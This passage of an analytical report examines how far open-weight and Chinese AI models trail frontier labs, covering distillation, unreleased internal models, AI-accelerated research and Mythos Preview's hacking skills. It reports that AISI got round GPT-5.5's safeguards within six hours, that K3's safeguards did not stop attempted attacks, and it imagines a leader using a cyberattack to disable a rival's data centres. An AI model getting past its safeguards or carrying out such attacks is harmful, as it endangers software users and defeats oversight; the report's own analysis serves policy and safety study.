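Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity, and its 2026 estimate is 4 to 7 months. Mozilla estimates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, a 4.4-month lag would disappear after about 11 months, in August 2027. But METR's own recent estimate is that the leading models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, and if that is right, open models are not catching up.

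An earlier extrapolation of the trend has failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin examined the lag on the Intelligence Index and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

Fable 5 offers another test of the halving claim, and the result depends on whose tests are used. If the wait had halved again from 146 days, an open-weight model would have matched Fable 5 in 73 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, K3 scored higher than Fable 5, and anyone could download K3 after 48 days, so the halving continued. On Raschka's index, K3 fell short of Fable 5 and the known upper limit on the wait is 148 days, which gives no sign of halving.

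Forecasts also depend on which index is used. Extending July's trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. They would match the ECI score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 161, in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. K3.1 Pro may already have matched it, since it passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index in November and scaling01 puts Fable 5's ECI score at 160. If so, Chinese models took about seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview.

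The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because progress has sped up. Before April 2024, a four-month lag meant a difference of less than 3 ECI points. At the pace since then, it means almost 5. thezvi makes this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but at a time when each month brought more progress.

### How much came from Claude

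Part of K3's ability may come from distilling Claude. Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, while DeepSeek has denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples. Outsiders can't determine how much material any company collected or how much it helped.

thezvi thinks that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, contributed to K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, which is too short for Fable's outputs to have shaped most of K3's pretraining. It is long enough to affect the final stages, where a relatively small number of good examples can make a large difference. This fits thezvi's impression that K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its pretraining.

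K3's size is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. It was by far the largest open-weight model, and its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A sudden benefit from distilling Fable should have put it above that trend, though the trend would already include the effect of any steady distillation over several years.

scaling01 found that Chinese companies had been improving faster on the Intelligence Index than American ones since between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. This could be because large-scale distillation started then. But the index also includes skills that are easy to practise, and companies that are behind can see which approaches have worked for the leaders. The comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

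The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. The public versions of leading US models have safeguards against use in cyberattacks, which UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off for their tests. A company that copied answers from the public versions would therefore collect few good examples of attacks. This doesn't explain K3's low score in advanced mathematics, where such safeguards wouldn't apply.

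Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. If distillation made a follower's chips five times as effective, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still have the equivalent of only half. Stopping distillation would then lengthen the lag, but so would limiting the follower's access to chips, because it needs them to use what it copied.

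According to thezvi, some people respond to every strong Chinese model by arguing that the United States should sell China more chips, or that American companies should drop their precautions. He thinks selling more chips would be disastrous because it would help Chinese companies run their models and train better ones. Overstating K3's capabilities therefore matters for policy. Before K3's release, US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

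### A matching score and a matching product

Cloutier and colleagues report that their staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 scored higher on their tests. They say this is because Anthropic has better software around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. K3 also got its published scores at maximum effort, where it typically writes far more text per task than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol does in similar tests. This makes K3 slower and reduces its price advantage.

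That price advantage depends on the comparison. According to Cross, K3 cost about a fifth as much as Fable 5, while Mozilla's report put the best open model's list price at 30% of Fable 5's. K3 was only 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8.

The price of an attempt also matters less than the price of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

An open-weight model that costs a fifth as much per attempt as a closed one can still cost more per success. If it succeeds once in ten attempts and the closed model succeeds seven times, like K3 and the best closed model on the network attack, each success costs 40% more, not counting the cost of checking failures. UK AISI found large savings on tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

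Being able to download K3 is also less useful because the model is so large. Its files total about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Most users therefore rent K3 from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed model. The best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below it.

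Open-weight models have nevertheless won a large share of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Closed models, however, took 96% of its revenue between May and September 2025. The revenue figure is a year older, and open models have improved since, but it shows how much use and revenue can differ when one product is much cheaper.

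Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive, automated work, and argues that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. Once an open model can do a task, its price falls sharply. Companies selling closed models keep their customers by making new and more valuable tasks possible, so they could lose each lead within five months and still earn most of the money.

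A model can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it trails the best ones. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models get a few months to fix weaknesses before attackers can run similar models on their own machines.

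## Unreleased models and whether AI-run research will make leads last

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test, so they often omit a company's best model. When METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company had three unreleased models that had finished training since July. OpenAI's October mathematics results also came from an unreleased model. Companies use such models in their own research, so a leader could pull away from its rivals months before any ranking showed it. So far, though, the other leading companies have usually turned out to have similar models.

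### What the rankings miss

AI companies have had unreleased models for years. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. Unlike those earlier models, today's unreleased models help to build their successors.

The size of the hidden advantage is hard to judge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi recounts that Anthropic kept the first of its three models, Model 2, for internal use and described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that this figure is too low, because Anthropic may not have trained an internal research model in general skills. Its lead was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's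 researchers.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. A company can therefore get more out of a model than its customers can, even when both have the same one.

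A model can be missing from a ranking even after its developer announces it. Claude Mythos Preview has an ECI score of about 161, probably higher than any model on sale when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. But few people could use it, and Epoch AI's list of leaders has OpenAI in first place throughout that spring.

### Claude Mythos and its followers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, before giving Mythos Preview to staff, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. Staff began using it on 24 February and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require these limits.

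About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to Lawfare (October 2026), the US government used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Mythos, Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the third from the UK's AISI, and the last from *How good is Mythos?*.

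| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest short hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Full completions of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same attack in May, with a newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| CyberGym, a test on flaws in real software | 83.1% | 81.8% |

The difference on the short tasks is within the margin of error. OpenAI matched Anthropic on most of these tests in just over two weeks, though the newer version of Mythos Preview soon moved ahead again.

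Mythos Preview had a longer lead in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put it about seven months ahead of the trend on that skill and well ahead of GPT-5.5. If rivals followed the trend, they would have caught up in November, which is within the range Anthropic predicted. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding unknown flaws in real software. Its users found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, but they were spending far more than usual on the search.

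The sixteen days depend on when the companies chose to publish. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 58 days before GPT-5.5 came out. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 for h days before its release, then

internal lag = 58 − h

If OpenAI waited 42 days to release its model, as Anthropic did, it was 16 days behind Anthropic internally, the same as the gap between their public releases. If it waited 90 days, it had its model a month before Anthropic did. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI waited, so they can't tell which company had its model first.

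In either case, OpenAI had too little time to copy Mythos Preview. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. If so, any company with a similarly strong general model will have that skill at about the same time.

Followers with less computing power took longer. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and in tests by UK AISI and CAISI it still completed the network attack less often than Mythos Preview had. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models, but cautions that this estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

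### Why leads could lengthen

If better AI speeds up research, the company with the best AI improves fastest and extends its lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected the effect to grow within a few years and widen the gap between companies with more and less computing power, even if the ratio of their computing power stayed the same. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests this is happening sooner than Epoch AI expected.

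AI may already be helping some leading companies more than others. *My picture of the present in AI* predicts a greater engineering speedup from AI at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and a substantially greater one at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If one company's research runs at twice the old pace and a rival's at 1.5 times, the first company gains six months of progress on its rival each year, measured at the old pace.

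Money could have a similar effect, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. By his figures, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Fortune reported that its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year (1.47^4).

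The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research matters most for companies that are already short of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Secrecy could also protect a lead. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Hiding what was speeding up its research would achieve nothing if rivals already knew it, so Anthropic must think it knows something they don't. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to present its methods as valuable. It is also unclear from the redactions how long the information will stay secret.

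Keeping a model private also prevents distillation, because rivals can't train on answers they never see. Epoch AI lists this as one of the limits on distillation. This limit would matter much more if companies kept their best models private for many months at a time.

### Why leads could stay short

Methods still spread through people who change jobs, published papers and the products themselves, as Luke Sernau argued in Google's leaked "no moat" memo. Borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, but they can close most of the gap between two companies with similar computing power.

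Rivals could also catch up through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The recipe is harder to protect because one person could remember the main idea behind a new training method, while a large model's weights can take up more than a terabyte.

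Automated research could make leaks less common, because a company that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people who can take its secrets to a rival. But if AI finds ideas easily, a rival's AI may find the same ones without any leak.

Rivals can also speed up at the same time, and if two companies both double their pace, neither gains any time on the other. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both scored well above that trend, within weeks of each other. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve much faster in 2026.

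The record so far supports this view, at least for the richest companies. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, but when Anthropic took first place in November 2026, OpenAI roughly tied it eight days later. Leads may last longer once AI does more than assist human researchers. The case for longer leads is much stronger when the companies behind have far less computing power.

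### A leader and two followers

An invented example shows how the same acceleration affects different rivals. A leader gains 1 index point a month for six months, then 2 points a month for six months, then 4. Two followers start three months behind. The well-funded follower has enough computing power to repeat everything the leader did, three months later. The poorer follower needs a month to cover what the leader covered in three-quarters of a month. After t months,

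lag = 3 + (1 − r) · t

where r is the number of months of the leader's path that a follower covers in one month. It is 1 for the well-funded follower and 0.75 for the poorer one.

| Month | Leader's recent speed, points a month | Well-funded follower | Poorer follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months, 3 points behind | 3 months, 3 points behind |
| 6 | 1 | 3 months, 3 points behind | 4.5 months, 4.5 points behind |
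| 12 | 2 | 3 months, 6 points behind | 6 months, 12 points behind |
| 18 | 4 | 3 months, 12 points behind | 7.5 months, 27 points behind |

The well-funded follower stays three months behind the leader, but its gap in points quadruples because the leader is improving four times as fast as before. The poorer follower's gap grows ninefold because it also falls further behind in time.

A follower can have an r above 1 if it learns from the leader which experiments to skip. With an r of 1.25, it would catch up in a year.

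Open-weight developers' lag has not changed much since 2023, so their r has been roughly 1, even though many of them have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because the ratio of their computing power to the leaders' has not changed much either. If that is right, r will fall below 1 when the ratio worsens, which may happen soon. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production limit Chinese companies. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though smuggled or rented chips could help Chinese companies.

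The example also assumes that the leader keeps accelerating. If new ideas become hard to find and the leader slows down, a follower three months behind will soon be almost as capable.

### Whether three months could be decisive

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead, but by the autumn of 2027 the leading Chinese company is only about two months behind. By then, OpenBrain's AI is making progress about 50 times as fast as humans alone would, so a two-month lead equals 100 months of progress at the ordinary rate, or more than eight years. At twice the ordinary rate, the pace METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals only six months of ordinary progress.

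Even an eight-year advantage in software would take time to use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, discovered software flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them. Building factories and running drug trials take even longer. A three-month lead would be decisive only if the leader used it to do something its rival could not later undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres with a cyberattack. That is easier to imagine if research moves at 50 times its normal pace than if it moves at twice its normal pace.

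### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead could stop improving its models for a while and work on making them safe. If it is three months ahead and stops for two, it is still a month ahead when it resumes, provided nobody steals its work.

Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview widely and gave defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But OpenAI began selling a model with similar skills sixteen days later. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request AISI tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version was secure.

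The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's caution may have been unnecessary, or that the company lacked the chips to serve more customers. Mythos Preview's lead in writing attacks is a reason to think the caution was worthwhile. Still, a company that had relied on Anthropic's forecast to plan six months of safety work would have lost most of its lead in the first three weeks.

That uncertainty is a serious problem for any plan to use a lead to slow down. Rivals hide their best models too, so the leader doesn't know how much time it has. Publicly visible leads are also too short for such plans. Fable 5.2 was alone in first place for eight days. Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research is 14 days, and the delay to its next pretraining run is six weeks, about five times as long as Fable 5.2's lead. If OpenAI doesn't slow down as well, Anthropic could lose the lead because of such delays.

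A company also has to choose when to use its lead for safety research. A month of research may achieve more later, when better AI can help with it, which is a reason to wait as long as possible. But by then the models are more dangerous, a thief has more to steal, and the company may have lost its lead.

In AI 2027's more hopeful ending, OpenBrain slows down, and the US government transfers computing power to it from other American companies so that it can stay ahead of China. Lifland and colleagues now favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, far longer than any lead since GPT-4, so his plan also depends on rivals slowing down. His main American rivals backed his call in September, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

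### What would show that leads are lengthening

A growing gap in index points would not show that leads are lasting longer, because the well-funded follower in the example falls further behind in points while its lag in time stays the same. The better measure is how long rivals take to match each new capability, including those nobody has matched yet.

One such test has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that has no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet tried other companies' models on it, so nobody knows whether OpenAI is ahead.

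GPT-6 Astra was available by mid-September. If neither Anthropic nor Google has a model that can solve Zero Energy by mid-March 2027, OpenAI's lead on this test will have lasted at least six months. One such lead would not establish a trend, since OpenAI has stayed in first place on the ECI for six months three times before. Several in a row, on different kinds of work, would be much harder to explain by chance.

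Public tests still can't show when unreleased models reached a given level of capability. An evaluator with access to at least two companies could record when each one's internal models first reached a given score, and publish the dates a few months later without revealing any methods. METR has shown that a company will share such scores with outsiders, and Anthropic has promised to let embedded third-party evaluators work inside the company. If the internal lag between Anthropic and OpenAI grew from one generation of models to the next, that would be direct evidence that leads were lengthening, even if the two companies kept releasing their models within days of each other.
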